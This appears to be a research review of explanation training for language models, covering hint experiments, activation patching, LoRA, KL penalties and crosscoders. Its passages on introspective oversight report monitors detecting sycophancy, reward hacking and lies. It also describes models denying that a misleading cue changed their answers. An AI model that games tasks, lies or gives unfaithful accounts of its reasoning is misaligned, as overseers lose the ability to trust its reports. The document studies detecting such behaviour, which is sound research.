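# How training a model to explain itself changes the model being explained

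## What it means to train a model to explain itself

If a user asks a large language model why it gave some answer, it will usually supply a fluent reason, but nothing in its ordinary training requires that reason to describe the computation that produced the answer. Explanation training tries to make the model's explanations match the computation. Researchers use experiments to find the right explanation for many small pieces of a model's behaviour, then train a model on those explanations or reward it for producing them. The model being explained is the *target model*, and whichever network produces the explanations is the *explainer*.

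When a model is trained to explain itself, training changes the same weights that produce the behaviour it is explaining. The *current model*, which gives the explanations, is therefore no longer quite the same as the *original model*, which the researchers used to get the right answers.

### A question with a hint

Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) study this difficulty with a simple case in *Introspective Coupling*. They add the line "Hint: A" to a four-option question from MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, and the model answers A. When they remove the line and ask again, the model answers B. So if someone asks the model how its answer would change without the hint, the correct explanation is that it would change to B.

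The model's *weights* are the numbers that training sets, and they stay the same from one prompt to the next. Its *activations* are the numbers it computes for each prompt, so the hinted question and the bare one produce different activations from the same weights. Many of the activations that researchers study lie in the *residual stream*, a vector for each token that passes from layer to layer, with each layer adding to it. By the last layer, the vector at the end of the hinted prompt has to lead the model to choose A over B, so information about the hint's letter must somehow have reached that vector.

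A *feature* is a direction in the space of activations that responds to a recognisable property of the input. A hypothetical example is a feature that becomes active wherever a prompt suggests an answer. A *circuit* is a set of connected components that together carry out a computation. For instance, a hypothetical circuit might copy the letter after "Hint:" to the place where the model writes its reply. Features are hard to identify from single neurons. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) describes the superposition hypothesis, which holds that networks store more features than they have neurons, as overlapping combinations. Researchers train a separate network, called a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), to pull these combinations apart. In the notation of *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), an encoder E turns an activation vector h into a long list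 of feature strengths, z = E(h), nearly all of them zero, and a decoder D rebuilds an approximation of h, ĥ = D(z).

To find out which activations matter, researchers use *activation patching*. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes this as overwriting some activations during one run with activations stored from a run on another input, and observing the effect on the output. With the hint question, a researcher could store the activations for "Hint: A", then run the prompt with "Hint: C" and, in one layer, replace the activation at the hint's letter with the stored one. If the answer moves towards A, that activation was enough to carry the hint's influence. *PatchLens* (2026), an account of these methods for non-experts, interprets an unchanged answer as meaning that the information lay elsewhere. A real experiment repeats the test over many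 layers, positions and pairs of prompts.

*Fine-tuning* is further training of a finished model on a new dataset, and in its full form it can adjust every weight. Low-rank adaptation, or *LoRA*, leaves each original weight matrix W unchanged and trains a small addition called an *adapter*, so that the layer computes with W + BA, where B and A are two thin matrices. *LoRA* (2021), which introduced the method, reports that it reduces the number of trainable parameters for the language model GPT-3 by up to 10,000 times. While the adapter is attached, the model may well answer the hint question differently, but removing the adapter restores the original model exactly.

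### What an explanation can be about

The hint question is about part of the input, but explanations can be about other things, and the way to find the correct answer depends on what is being explained. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives a general form for this training. Some procedure T, outside the explainer, takes the target model M and a question q and returns the correct explanation, T(M, q). Training then makes the explainer more likely to give that explanation by minimising the average of −log p(T(M, q) | q) over many questions. T is the loss's only standard of correctness, so the explainer can only learn what T measures.

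For the influence of part of the input, T is the experiment already described, which runs the target with and without the hint and compares the answers. Li and colleagues train the explainer to say whether the answer changes and what it is without the hint. They need many examples of both outcomes, because if a hint always works, an explainer can score well by always saying "would change". So they worded the hint differently for different models. The hint for Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, plainly stated the answer. The hint for Llama-3.1-8B, a model of similar size from Meta, gave the answer to "the previous, unrelated question".

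Other groups vary the experiment. Because a model's reply can vary from run to run, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, sample several replies to the original prompt and several to an edited one, then compare the most common answers. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, study explanations written in free prose. In one example, Jordan stays late at the office to finish a colleague's report, and the model has to pick a motive. The researchers insert the word "secretly" and check whether the model's choice changes from helpfulness to taking credit. They define a faithful explanation as one that mentions the inserted word if and only if the word changed the decision.

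All these labels are based on behaviour, so they show whether the hint mattered but not how it mattered inside the network. A model could predict its own susceptibility quite well from a general sense of which questions are hard, with no access to its own workings. Zeng and colleagues say that their scores do not distinguish this from prediction that does use such access.

An explainer can also be trained to answer questions about interventions on the target's internal activations. Li and colleagues give the target "Paris is the capital of" and replace an activation with the one from "Rome is the capital of". The label records whether the output changes from "France" and, if so, to what. The explainer receives the text, the token position, the layers and the patched activation, which they insert into its input as if it were another token. As with the hints, they had to balance the data, because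 most patches don't change the output and an explainer could otherwise do well by learning which positions and layers usually matter.

A feature's description is a phrase, such as "city names", for the kinds of text that activate its direction. No single experiment can settle what a feature represents, so automated methods search for the phrase that best predicts the feature's activity. A "simulator" model reads each candidate description and predicts where in a text the feature should be active. The method keeps the description whose predictions correlate best with the real activations. For their SAE features, Li and colleagues took descriptions from Neuronpedia, a public catalogue.

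These labels seem the least reliable. Li and colleagues reviewed 100 explanations that an automatic judge had scored at zero, and attributed more than 40% of the failures to poor labels and about 27% to mistakes by the explainer. For example, one feature was active on phrases like "rather than", but its label described technical terms for computational processes. The trained explainer's answer, phrases that indicate comparison or contrast, was marked wrong even though it was the better description.

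An explanation can also describe a learned tendency, something the model does across many prompts. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tune copies of a base model to have known quirks, such as adding mistakes when a user asks for a spelling correction, so they don't have to discover the right explanation. They write the label as a first-person statement of the quirk. To make the training text for a quirk, they usually prompt the base model to act it out and have a second model discard the outputs that don't show it. The label correctly describes the quirk they trained into the copy, but not anything else the copy may have learned during fine-tuning.

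### Why developers train for it

Without such training, small models do very badly. Guo and colleagues gave the original Qwen3-8B a few worked examples in the prompt and tested it on three tasks. The first was the hint question. The second asked whether the model's verdict on a moral dispute from Reddit depends on how a system prompt frames the story, and the third asked whether its refusal of a request depends on the role a system prompt gives the user. The untrained model's *explanation match*, the share of its explanations that agree exactly with the correct one, was only 14–18%. On the hint question, an explanation combines one of two verdicts (changed or unchanged) with one of four letters, so a blind guess would be right 12.5% of the time. The other two tasks have two possible answers instead of four, so a blind guess would be right 25% of the time, which is above the model's score.

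Some of this failure may come from misusing the answer template. On a related set of nonsense questions, Guo and colleagues noticed that the untrained model tended to write the hinted letter where the template calls for the unhinted one. But Li and colleagues designed their prompts so that the model would almost always reply in a valid format, and it still did about as poorly, with 8.9% exact match on hint questions and 5.0% on activation patching. Their untrained Qwen3-8B predicted a change on only 8.6% of the hint questions, although the hint changed its answer on roughly half of them.

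Larger models do better, though not reliably. Zeng and colleagues added a short misleading statement to a school-level arithmetic problem. It changed GPT-5.5's answer from the correct 623 to 622 in nine of ten trials, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's in all ten. When shown both versions and asked whether its answer would differ, each model answered no.

A model that could answer such questions correctly would save a good deal of work, because describing features and tracing circuits takes many experiments, while asking the model takes one run. Shenoy and colleagues have auditing in mind. Fine-tuning can give a model behaviour that its developers did not intend or that someone has hidden, which would be far easier to find if the model could report it. Cheah and colleagues warn that reasoning which sounds right but had no part in the decision gives a safety auditor a false record of how the decision was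 made. Li and colleagues would still check a model's account of itself against more rigorous methods wherever the stakes are high.

### Whose behaviour the explanation describes

The source of the labels is a third role, alongside the target model and the explainer. It is the model, at a particular point in its training, on which the researchers ran their experiments. One network can fill all three roles, as Qwen3-8B does at the start of the hint example. The first update to its weights separates the roles, because the labels still come from the original model while the explanations come from the current one.

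Suppose training has also made the model less suggestible, so that it answers B with or without the hint. The label is still "the answer would change to B", which is false for the current model, but the training loss still rewards the old explanation. The change in the model's answers is an example of *behavioural drift*, a change in a model's ordinary answers caused by training on something else. The usual measure of drift is *behavioural match*, the share of test inputs on which the current and original models give the same answers.

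Researchers disagree about whether the labels need to be recomputed as the model changes. Cheah and colleagues argue that faithfulness has "no static ground truth", because it depends on the decisions of one specific model, so they recompute the labels from the current model at every training step. Zeng and colleagues compute most of their labels once, from the original model, arguing that LoRA updates are small and preserve most of its behaviour. When they tried refreshing the labels periodically, they found no significant difference in performance. This result supports reusing labels in LoRA training like theirs, but it is weaker evidence about full fine-tuning, where Guo and colleagues find considerable drift unless they add *behavioural regularisation*, a penalty that keeps the model's answers close to the original ones.

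The right target model depends on what the explanation is for. A developer about to release the newly trained model needs an explanation of that model. Someone studying a published model needs an explanation of the original, and has little use for a description of a variant that exists only because of the study. Li and colleagues take the second view. They hold the target fixed and train only the explainer, and they concede in a footnote that this is not self-explanation in the strictest sense.

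After training, an explanation may fit the original model, the current model or neither. In the example, "would change to B" fits the original and "would stay at B" fits the current model. "Would change to D" fits neither, but an explainer that has learned only what explanations usually look like could easily produce it. On most test questions, the original and current models behave alike, so an explanation that fits one also fits the other. Only questions where the models behave differently can show which one an explanation fits, so Guo and colleagues score each explanation against both.

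Three designs aim to keep the training of explanations from disturbing the model they describe:

- An *explainer head* is a separate output module that reads the network's internal activations and produces the explanations, while the ordinary output goes on producing the answers.
- A *frozen copy* is a copy of the target model whose weights never change while researchers train the explainer, as in the work of Li and colleagues.
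- A removable adapter, which Shenoy and colleagues use, changes the model only while someone is asking it for an explanation.

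## How explanation training changes the model's answers

Explanation training changes the model's answers to ordinary questions, even though the loss is computed only on the explanations. This happens because the same weights produce both.

### How the update reaches the answers

For the hint question, Guo and colleagues combine the hinted prompt, the question about removing the hint and the correct explanation, in that order, into one training text. The model processes the whole text in one pass, so the hinted prompt goes through the same layers as when a user sends it on its own. The loss covers only the model's predictions for the words of the explanation.

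Training still changes the weights behind those earlier predictions, even though it ignores the predictions themselves. To predict "B" in the explanation, the model uses activations it computed at the question, the options and the hint, and those activations depend on weights in almost every layer. Backpropagation calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the loss, and the optimiser moves every trainable weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Even a one-word target is enough: *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) trains models to reply only Yes or No, and the resulting update reaches adapters on all the linear layers.

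The next time a user asks the hinted question, the model answers it with the changed weights. Its answer will usually stay the same if it preferred one option by a wide margin, but if A was only just ahead of B, a small shift in the scores is enough to make it answer B.

### A network small enough to work by hand

The same thing happens in a network with two weights, w and v. The network takes an input x and computes one activation, h = w·x. Its ordinary answer is 2h. It also produces a report, v·h, which should equal half its answer. At the start, x = 1, w = 1 and v = 0.5, so the answer is 2 and the report is 0.5. The training label is the correct report, 1.

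The loss is ½(report − 1)², which does not contain the answer at all. Its derivatives with respect to the two weights are:

- for v: (report − 1) · h = −0.5 × 1 = −0.5
- for w: (report − 1) · v · x = −0.5 × 0.5 × 1 = −0.25

With a step size of 0.4, v rises by 0.2 to 0.7 and w rises by 0.1 to 1.1. The report is now 0.7 × 1.1 = 0.77, which is closer to the label. But the answer has also moved from 2 to 2.2, although no one trained it, so the correct report is now 1.1 while the label is still 1.

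If training continues in the same way, the report settles at 1 and the loss falls to zero. By then the answer is about 2.38, so a correct report would be 1.19. The network has learned to describe the original network correctly, but its report is 0.19 too low for its own current answer, and the training loss doesn't measure this error.

If w is frozen, the first step changes only v, which again becomes 0.7. The report is 0.7, slightly worse than before, but the answer is still 2 and the correct report is still 1. Further steps bring v to 1, where the report matches both the label and the network's own answer. Training is a little slower here because only one weight can change.

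The derivative for w is proportional to v, the strength with which the report depends on h. If v were zero, training the report would not change w, but the report also could not respond to changes in the answer. In this network at least, training the report changes the answer through the same connection that lets the report follow it.

### Adding a penalty for changed answers

Guo and colleagues leave the shared weights trainable and add a second term to the loss. Their objective is:

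loss = average of −log p(e | q) + λ · average of KL(p₀(y | x) ‖ p(y | x))

Here p is the current model's probabilities and p₀ is the original model's. The first term is the usual cross-entropy loss on explanations, where q is the question and e is the original model's correct explanation. In the second term, x is an ordinary prompt and y is an ordinary answer. The second term's weight, λ, is 1 in the main experiments.

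The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. It is the sum over all possible answers y of p₀(y) · log(p₀(y)/p(y)), where p₀ is the original model's probability and p is the current model's. Suppose the original model gave A a probability of 80% and B 20%. The divergence is 0 if the current model gives the same probabilities, about 0.03 if it gives 70% and 30%, and about 0.19 if it gives 50% each.

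The derivative of the divergence with respect to the model's score for any answer is p(y) − p₀(y). This is zero before training begins, because the two models still agree, so the first update is the same with or without the penalty, however large λ is. The penalty starts to pull the answers back only after they have moved.

The small network shows this too. Its answer is a single number, so a suitable penalty is λ · ½(answer − 2)², which is λ times the KL divergence if each answer is the centre of a bell curve with a variance of 1. With λ = 0.5, the penalty has no effect on the first step, because the answer starts at exactly 2, and the step again gives w = 1.1 and v = 0.7. At the second step, the derivative of the explanation loss with respect to w is (0.77 − 1) × 0.7 = −0.161, which would push w up again. The penalty adds 0.5 × (2.2 − 2) × 2 = 0.2 to this derivative, making it 0.039. So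 w falls slightly, to 1.084, and the answer falls from 2.2 to 2.17. Without the penalty, the answer would have risen to 2.33.

| | w | v | Answer | Report | Correct report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| One step, with or without penalty | 1.1 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 0.77 | 1.1 |
| Two steps, no penalty | 1.164 | 0.801 | 2.33 | 0.93 | 1.16 |
| Two steps, with penalty | 1.084 | 0.801 | 2.17 | 0.87 | 1.08 |
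| Two steps, w frozen | 1 | 0.82 | 2 | 0.82 | 1 |

With more steps, the penalised network ends with both weights at 1, as the frozen one does. This is possible because v affects only the report, so v can fit the label while the other weight returns to its old value. A language model under full fine-tuning has no weights set aside for explanations. Its billions of weights may still allow it to satisfy both terms, but this isn't guaranteed, so the remaining drift has to be measured.

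### How far Qwen3-8B drifts

Guo and colleagues measure drift on Hint-MMLU, which is all 14,042 questions of the MMLU test set with a hint added. They train on 90% of the questions and hold out the rest. They count a question as a behavioural match only if the current model gives the same answer as the original model both with the hint and without it.

The match with the original answers, measured during training as a running average over batches, settles at about 86% with the penalty. Without the penalty, it falls to about 54%, with a sharp drop in the first 1,000 steps. A model trained only to explain itself therefore changed at least one of its two answers on nearly half of the questions.

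Almost all of that change is in the answers given with the hint. Guo and colleagues do not say why, but one possible reason is the training text. Every explanation question contains the hinted prompt and asks what the model would answer without the hint. The question never appears without the hint. The model therefore gets a lot of practice giving the unhinted answer after reading a hinted prompt, and some of this may carry over when it answers the hinted prompt itself. That would make it less suggestible, like the model in the earlier example that came to answer B with or without the hint. No one has tested this directly.

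With the penalty, the match on held-out questions is about 80%. The 86% comes from questions used in training, where the penalty acted directly. On held-out questions, the penalty can help only indirectly, so the gap between the figures does not mean that the model drifted by another six points after training. The held-out figure is the better guide to how the trained model will behave in use.

The 80% comes from a series of runs in which Guo and colleagues replaced some or all of the explanation labels with labels from Llama-3.1-8B. The two models' correct explanations agree on only 53% of examples, but training on Llama's labels did not move Qwen's answers towards Llama's. Whatever the mixture of labels, Qwen's answers matched the original Qwen's about 80% of the time and Llama's about 55% of the time. With the penalty in place, drift therefore depended very little on which model's behaviour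 the explanations described.

Guo and colleagues sorted the regularised model's behaviour by which answer it gives and whether the hint changes that answer. Individual questions had moved between categories, but each category kept roughly its original share. The drift therefore doesn't make the model always do the same thing, and a developer who looked only at totals, such as how often hints succeed, could easily miss it.

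The match depends on both the strength of the penalty and the learning rate. When Guo and colleagues varied the penalty weight λ over five orders of magnitude, the match rose steeply at around 0.005, so a penalty 200 times weaker than their usual one already produces much of the improvement. Across six learning rates from 0.000005 to 0.0001, the match fell as the rate rose. In a separate experiment at five times the usual rate, the match was only about 50% even with the penalty, but that experiment also recomputed the explanation labels at every step, so the rate may not be the whole cause. The small network suggests that larger steps hurt because the penalty responds only to drift that has already happened, and a larger step does more damage before the penalty can respond.

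These results are for full fine-tuning, but LoRA also affects ordinary answers while its adapter is attached. If we froze w in the small network and trained an added number d, so that h = (w + d)·x, the first step would set d to 0.1 and the answer would again be 2.2.

Guo and colleagues tried LoRA at six ranks from 32 to 256. The rank is the width of the two thin matrices, and a higher rank allows more complicated changes. The answers drifted at every rank, though less than under full fine-tuning, which partly supports Zeng and colleagues' case for reusing labels with LoRA. But Guo and colleagues kept the KL penalty on in these runs, so we can't tell from them how far the answers would drift under LoRA without it.

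### Effects on general benchmarks

Explanation training might leave a model's answers to hint questions unchanged but make it worse at other tasks. Guo and colleagues ran general benchmarks on the original Qwen3-8B and two trained versions. One had learned to explain its responses to hints and also trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and chatbots. The other had learned to explain its refusals and also trained on FineWeb, a large body of ordinary web text. The scores are percentages.

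| Benchmark | Original | Hint explanations and WildChat | Refusal explanations and FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 55.5 | 57.8 | 55.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 57.1 | 57.4 | 56.8 |
| Winogrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) | 68.1 | 71.4 | 72.2 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 73.0 | 72.3 | 72.7 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 54.5 | 54.8 | 47.8 |
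| GSM8K (school arithmetic problems) | 87.3 | 85.6 | 82.6 |

Most of the changes are small, and some are improvements, but the second model lost 6.7 points on TruthfulQA and 4.6 on GSM8K. The results don't show whether explanation training caused those losses or the gains on Winogrande, because both models were training on other data at the same time. Training a chat model on raw web text could plausibly make it worse at arithmetic on its own. Separating the two causes would require a third model trained on FineWeb without explanations, but the comparison here is only with the original model.

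The steady MMLU score is also limited evidence that the model's answers stayed the same. Hint-MMLU is built from the MMLU test questions, so the penalty discouraged the first model from changing its answers to most of the questions on which the benchmark then scored it. The score is also an average, so it can stay the same while individual answers change. If a model misses 20 questions it used to get right and correctly answers 20 it used to miss, its accuracy is unchanged even though 40 answers are different.

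### What other studies measured

Few other studies report anything like Guo and colleagues' match figures, and the checks they do report are hard to compare with one another.

Karvonen and colleagues study unexpected behaviour in realistic conversations instead of planted hints. In 26 of 30 attempts to explain a piece of code, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of numbers that a function could return. When the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one of 30 attempts. They turn experiments like this into yes-or-no questions about whether a given edit would change the model's behaviour. They then use LoRA to train the model on the answers, with about 37,000 examples for Qwen3-8B.

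Karvonen and colleagues mention a side effect in passing but don't report its size. Qwen3-8B can either answer at once or "think" first by writing out its reasoning. The training examples all had it answer at once, and ordinary training on them degraded its ability to use the thinking mode.

Karvonen and colleagues also trained a version with a KL penalty, partly because they worried that the labels would go out of date as the model changed. They apply the penalty to general chat, in only 1% of the training samples, whereas Guo and colleagues apply theirs to the same kind of prompt that the explanations are about. On held-out conversations, the model's KL divergence from the original was 0.03, which Karvonen and colleagues compare to the effect of storing a model's weights in 4 bits instead of 16. The model also kept its ability to think. They conclude that its behaviour on ordinary prompts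 is "essentially unchanged", and suggest that developers could add self-explanation at the very end of training without disturbing the results of earlier training.

That seems a reasonable reading of the figure, but the evidence has two gaps. They give no KL figure for the model trained without the penalty, so it is unclear how much drift the penalty prevented. A low average divergence also does not show how many answers changed, because a model can assign nearly the same probabilities as before to most words and still answer differently in the few close cases that hints and similar cues affect. They call the experiment preliminary and ran it only on the smaller of their two models.

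*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) adds a third speaker, called the observer, to the conversation between the user and the assistant. The observer answers questions about what the assistant did or will do, and the assistant never sees these exchanges. Training the observer still changes the assistant, because both are the same network, Qwen3.6-27B with a LoRA adapter.

To limit this, the researchers alternate observer training with *on-policy distillation*. The current model writes replies to ordinary prompts, and training moves its probabilities for each word of those replies towards the original model's. This serves the same purpose as the KL penalty, but the correction applies to text that the current model produces, including any new patterns it has learned. The researchers report that the assistant kept its capabilities, though its distribution of responses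 still shifted.

The assistant also became easier to monitor, which they had not been looking for. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a monitor gives a higher score to a random case of misbehaviour than to a random harmless case. Guessing would give 0.5. When they asked the assistant follow-up questions about its conduct, the average AUROC rose from 0.776 for the original to 0.892 for the trained version. All the other monitoring methods they compared with the observer also improved on average. The gains were largest for sycophancy and for answers swayed by irrelevant values, but most methods got worse at detecting reward hacking (cheating on a task's tests) and certain kinds of lie.

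The cause is uncertain. The assistant may now misbehave in ways that are easier to see in the transcript, the observer's skill at describing the assistant may have carried over to the assistant itself, or the assistant's internal activations may have become easier to read. An outside model that sees only the transcript improved the least, from 0.828 to 0.848, which is some evidence against the first explanation. The assistant's replies to follow-up questions are among its ordinary answers, and they changed even though the researchers had trained only the observer to give better ones. The change may be welcome, but it shows that using a separate observer does not by itself keep the assistant as it was.

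An earlier experiment was unusually well suited to measuring drift. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) first trained preferences into GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They invented 100 decision-makers, such as Macbeth shopping for a condo, and gave each one random weights between −100 and +100 for five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. They fine-tuned the models on 50 choices by each character without stating the weights. Then they had the models make new choices and used logistic regression to estimate the weights the models were applying. The estimates correlated closely with the assigned weights, at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini.

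When asked to state the weights, the models gave values that correlated with the applied ones at 0.54 and 0.50. A second round of fine-tuning, on correct statements for half of the characters, raised the correlations for the other half to 0.74 and 0.75.

This second round is explanation training, and it could have changed the preferences it was teaching the models to describe. Plunkett and colleagues do not report whether it did, and they publish no comparison of the weights before and after. They describe no new round of choices after the second fine-tuning, and they define the applied weights as those estimated before it. But a note in their statistical appendix refers to weights estimated "before or after introspection training", so they may have collected the choices again.

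This omission makes the improvement harder to interpret. If the later statements were scored against the earlier choices, they may describe preferences that the models no longer quite had. If they were scored against new choices, part of the gain could have come from the choices moving towards the statements. The second possibility is plausible because Plunkett and colleagues used the weights they had intended to implant as training labels, and these differed slightly from the weights the models had learned. To settle the question, one would give the models the same pairs of options again after the second round, re-estimate the weights and compare them with the old ones.

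## What happens to features and circuits

Explanation training can make an earlier description of a model's features or circuits wrong, even when the model's answers stay the same. Behavioural match compares only answers, so a model that scores 100% may still reach those answers in a new way.

### Three kinds of internal change

The simplest change is a rotation of a feature's direction. Suppose the original model represents a suggested answer along one direction, and on some prompt the activation is 10 units long and points exactly that way. If training rotates the direction by 20 degrees, the new activation has a component of 10 × cos 20° = 9.4 along the old direction and 10 × sin 20° = 3.4 at right angles to it. Researchers usually measure what a description misses by squared length, so the old direction misses 3.4² / 10², or about 12%, of the new activation.

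The answer doesn't have to change, because training can also adjust the later layers. If the weights of the layer that uses the feature rotate by the same 20 degrees, that layer still receives the full 10.

A description such as "active when the prompt suggests an answer" would probably still be accurate after this rotation, but interventions are less reliable. If the researcher deletes the activation's component along the old direction to remove the suggestion entirely, the later layer still receives about 1.2 of the original 10. After a 60-degree rotation, the old direction would give a reading of only 5 and miss 75% of the squared activation.

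Features can also appear or disappear. The original model might have a single feature that detects every kind of suggested answer, while the trained model has two, one for lines that begin "Hint:" and one for suggestions in ordinary prose. If the later layers treat both alike, the answers stay the same, but no single feature detects all suggestions anymore. Explanation training could also add a feature used for explaining, such as one that is active when a question asks about removing a hint. The old descriptions would then still be true, but the list of features would be incomplete.

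Sometimes the features stay the same and only the connections between them change. Suppose two attention heads (components that copy information from one token's position to another's) can both copy the hint's letter to the end of the prompt. The original model relies on the first head and the trained model on the second. Without patching, both models give the same answers, but patching the first head's output changes the answer only in the original model. Training could therefore make one of Li and colleagues' patching labels false.

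### Whether explanations and answers share computation

The most direct evidence about a language model's internals after explanation training comes from a patching experiment by Guo and colleagues, which tested whether the activations that produce the answer also produce the explanation.

The experiment uses pairs of questions that contain the same hint but have different explanations, because removing the hint would change the model's answer to one question and not the other. The model runs on both questions, then reruns on one with an activation copied from the other at a particular layer and token. This patching happens once while the model answers the hinted question and again while it explains how its answer would change. The explanation prompt begins with the hinted question, so the same layer and token can be patched in both cases.

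To compare the two effects, they use the *normalised logit difference* (NLD). A logit is the model's raw score for a possible next word, before it converts the scores into probabilities. The formula is:

NLD = (patched score − target score) / (source score − target score)

The patch copies an activation from one prompt, the source, into another, the target. The NLD is 0 if the patch leaves the target's score unchanged and 1 if it fully reproduces the source's score. For example, if the score is −2 on the target, 3 on the source and 0 on the target after the patch, the NLD is (0 + 2) / (3 + 2) = 0.4. For the answer, the score concerns the letter the model chooses with the hint. For the explanation, it concerns the verdict on whether the answer would change.

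For each layer and token they patched, Guo and colleagues measure the patch's average effect on the answer and its average effect on the explanation, then calculate the correlation between the two effects across all positions. The correlation is 0.20 in the original Qwen3-8B, 0.53 after explanation training without the penalty for changed answers, and 0.89 after training with it. Squaring these correlations shows that one effect linearly accounts for 4%, 28% and 79% of the variation in the other, respectively.

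In the regularised model, the positions where a patch changes the answer are mostly those where it changes the explanation. Guo and colleagues take this as evidence that the model has come to reuse the computation behind its answers when it explains them. That seems reasonable, because a model that based its explanations on something else, such as how hard the question looks, would probably depend on different positions. The unregularised model is a useful comparison because it had also learned to give many correct explanations of the original model. The original is a weaker comparison because it could hardly explain itself at all, so the correlation would probably have been low wherever its answers came from.

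The method is also rather coarse, because a patch replaces everything the model has stored at that layer and token, which may include many features. The answer and the explanation could depend on different features in the same place and still show a high correlation.

The correlation also doesn't show whether the answering circuit stayed the same, because each figure comes from a single model. In the two-weight network, the answer and the report are both multiples of h, so any patch to h changes them in proportion, and their correlation is perfect both before and after training, even though training changes w. A language model could similarly have moved its answering to other layers, and its explanations with it, and still have a correlation of 0.89. To test this, one would compare each patch's effect on the *answer* in the original model with its effect on the answer in the current one.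 Guo and colleagues patched both models, so they may already have most of the data, but they do not report this comparison.

They also repeated the experiment with the answers the model gives when the hint is absent, and the result was weaker. The effects on the unhinted answer and on the explanation were positively correlated when they copied activations from a question whose answer would change into one whose answer would not, but not when they copied in the opposite direction. The largest effects had an NLD of about 0.2 instead of 0.4. The unregularised model showed no significant correlation in either direction.

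Some of the weakness may be noise. Guo and colleagues had no hint to patch, so they had to use the last ten tokens of each prompt, which differ between the two questions. But a correct explanation has to state the unhinted answer, so shared computation would matter most here. They can't explain the asymmetry and call their mechanistic account incomplete.

### How the answering circuit can move

A related experiment gives some reason to think that the answering circuit itself may move. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (*Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, 2026) reuse the characters that Plunkett and colleagues invented, each of whom has hidden weights for five attributes. They use LoRA to train Qwen3-32B on the characters' choices but never train it to state the weights.

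The model learns to apply the intended weights when choosing well before it learns to state the weights it applies. After 1,000 training steps, the weights it applies correlate with the intended ones at 0.82, but the weights it states correlate with those it applies at only about 0.25. By 3,000 steps, the first correlation has risen to 0.92 and the second to 0.83.

To find out where the model stores the preferences, Atkinson and colleagues removed the adapter from successive layers. The later version responded to these removals five or six layers earlier than the first version did. The researchers suspect that preferences have to be stored early enough for the model's existing means of putting things into words to use them. A second experiment supports this, since Qwen3-14B stated its preferences much more accurately when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers than when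 they trained later layers too.

They then trained 32 matched pairs of models, each pair on a single new character. Both models in a pair chose well, but only one could state its preferences accurately. They used an approximation to patching to estimate how much each part of the adapter contributed to choosing and to stating preferences. Stating relied most on layer 38 in both groups, while choosing relied most on layer 38 in the accurate models and layer 49 in the inaccurate ones. The average similarity between the two patterns of contributions was 0.34 in the accurate models and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones, where 1 means identical. The two groups' scores overlap, so a low score is only weak evidence that an individual model states its preferences inaccurately.

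These pairs are a real case of models making similar choices by different internal routes. The two groups differed most in the layer behind their choices, while reporting was centred on the same layer in both. If explanation training also brings answering and reporting together by changing how the model answers, then the correlation of 0.89 would partly reflect a change in the answering circuit. This is a conjecture, because Atkinson and colleagues trained no model on explanations and can't say why the preferences move.

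### How to compare features before and after

A before-and-after comparison of features can start from an SAE trained on the original model. The researcher runs the current model on a large body of text, passes its activations through the old SAE and measures how well the SAE reconstructs them. A feature that has rotated will activate more weakly, and a new one will mostly appear as reconstruction error because the old SAE has no matching feature. It is hard to distinguish the two changes using the error alone.

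A *crosscoder* is a single autoencoder trained on both models at once. It takes their activations on the same text, produces one shared list of feature strengths, and rebuilds each model's activations with a separate decoder. Each feature therefore has two directions, one for each model. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), which adapts the method to narrow fine-tuning, compares the lengths of these directions. If the original model's share of their combined length is close to 1, the feature belongs only to the original model, and if it is about 0.5, both models have the feature. A feature that had rotated by 20 degrees without changing length would also score about 0.5, so detecting the rotation would require measuring the angle between the two directions.

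Crosscoders can also make a feature look new when it isn't. Earlier work had found concepts with a direction in the fine-tuned model but none in the original. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, 2025) trace some of these to how crosscoders are trained. The training penalty that limits the number of active features also increases with the length of each feature's directions, so it can shrink the original model's direction to zero even when both models represent the concept.

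Neither method can reliably show that the same features are now connected differently. To show that, researchers have to patch both models or look for features that affect a particular output. *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (2025) takes the second approach, using a crosscoder trained on a reasoning model and its base model. It selects the features that most affect whether the reasoning model writes "wait", then amplifies or suppresses them to see how the reasoning changes.

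No one appears to have published a feature-by-feature comparison of a language model before and after explanation training, so we have to infer its effects on features from other kinds of fine-tuning.

### What other fine-tuning changes

Ordinary chat training seems to leave most features recognisable. In 2024, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on the base versions of Mistral-7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B reconstructed the chat versions' activations almost as well as SAEs trained on the chat versions. The exception was the first Gemma 2B, whose weights differ by an unusually large amount between the two versions. Its base SAE did badly overall on the chat version, though some individual features still seemed to carry over. Good reconstruction makes large rotations of the feature directions unlikely, but it doesn't prove that each feature still has the same role.

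Explanation training is usually narrow, however, and narrow fine-tuning can leave clear traces in a model's activations. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) studied 33 models with specialised training, such as one trained on false facts about baking cakes. They ran each model and its original on 10,000 unrelated texts and averaged the difference between the two models' activations at each of the first five tokens. When they added this difference to the fine-tuned model's activations, the model wrote text resembling its fine-tuning data. An AI agent that had these results and sent each model only five prompts identified the general subject of the training for 91% of the models. An agent without the results identified it for 39%, even with 50 prompts per model.

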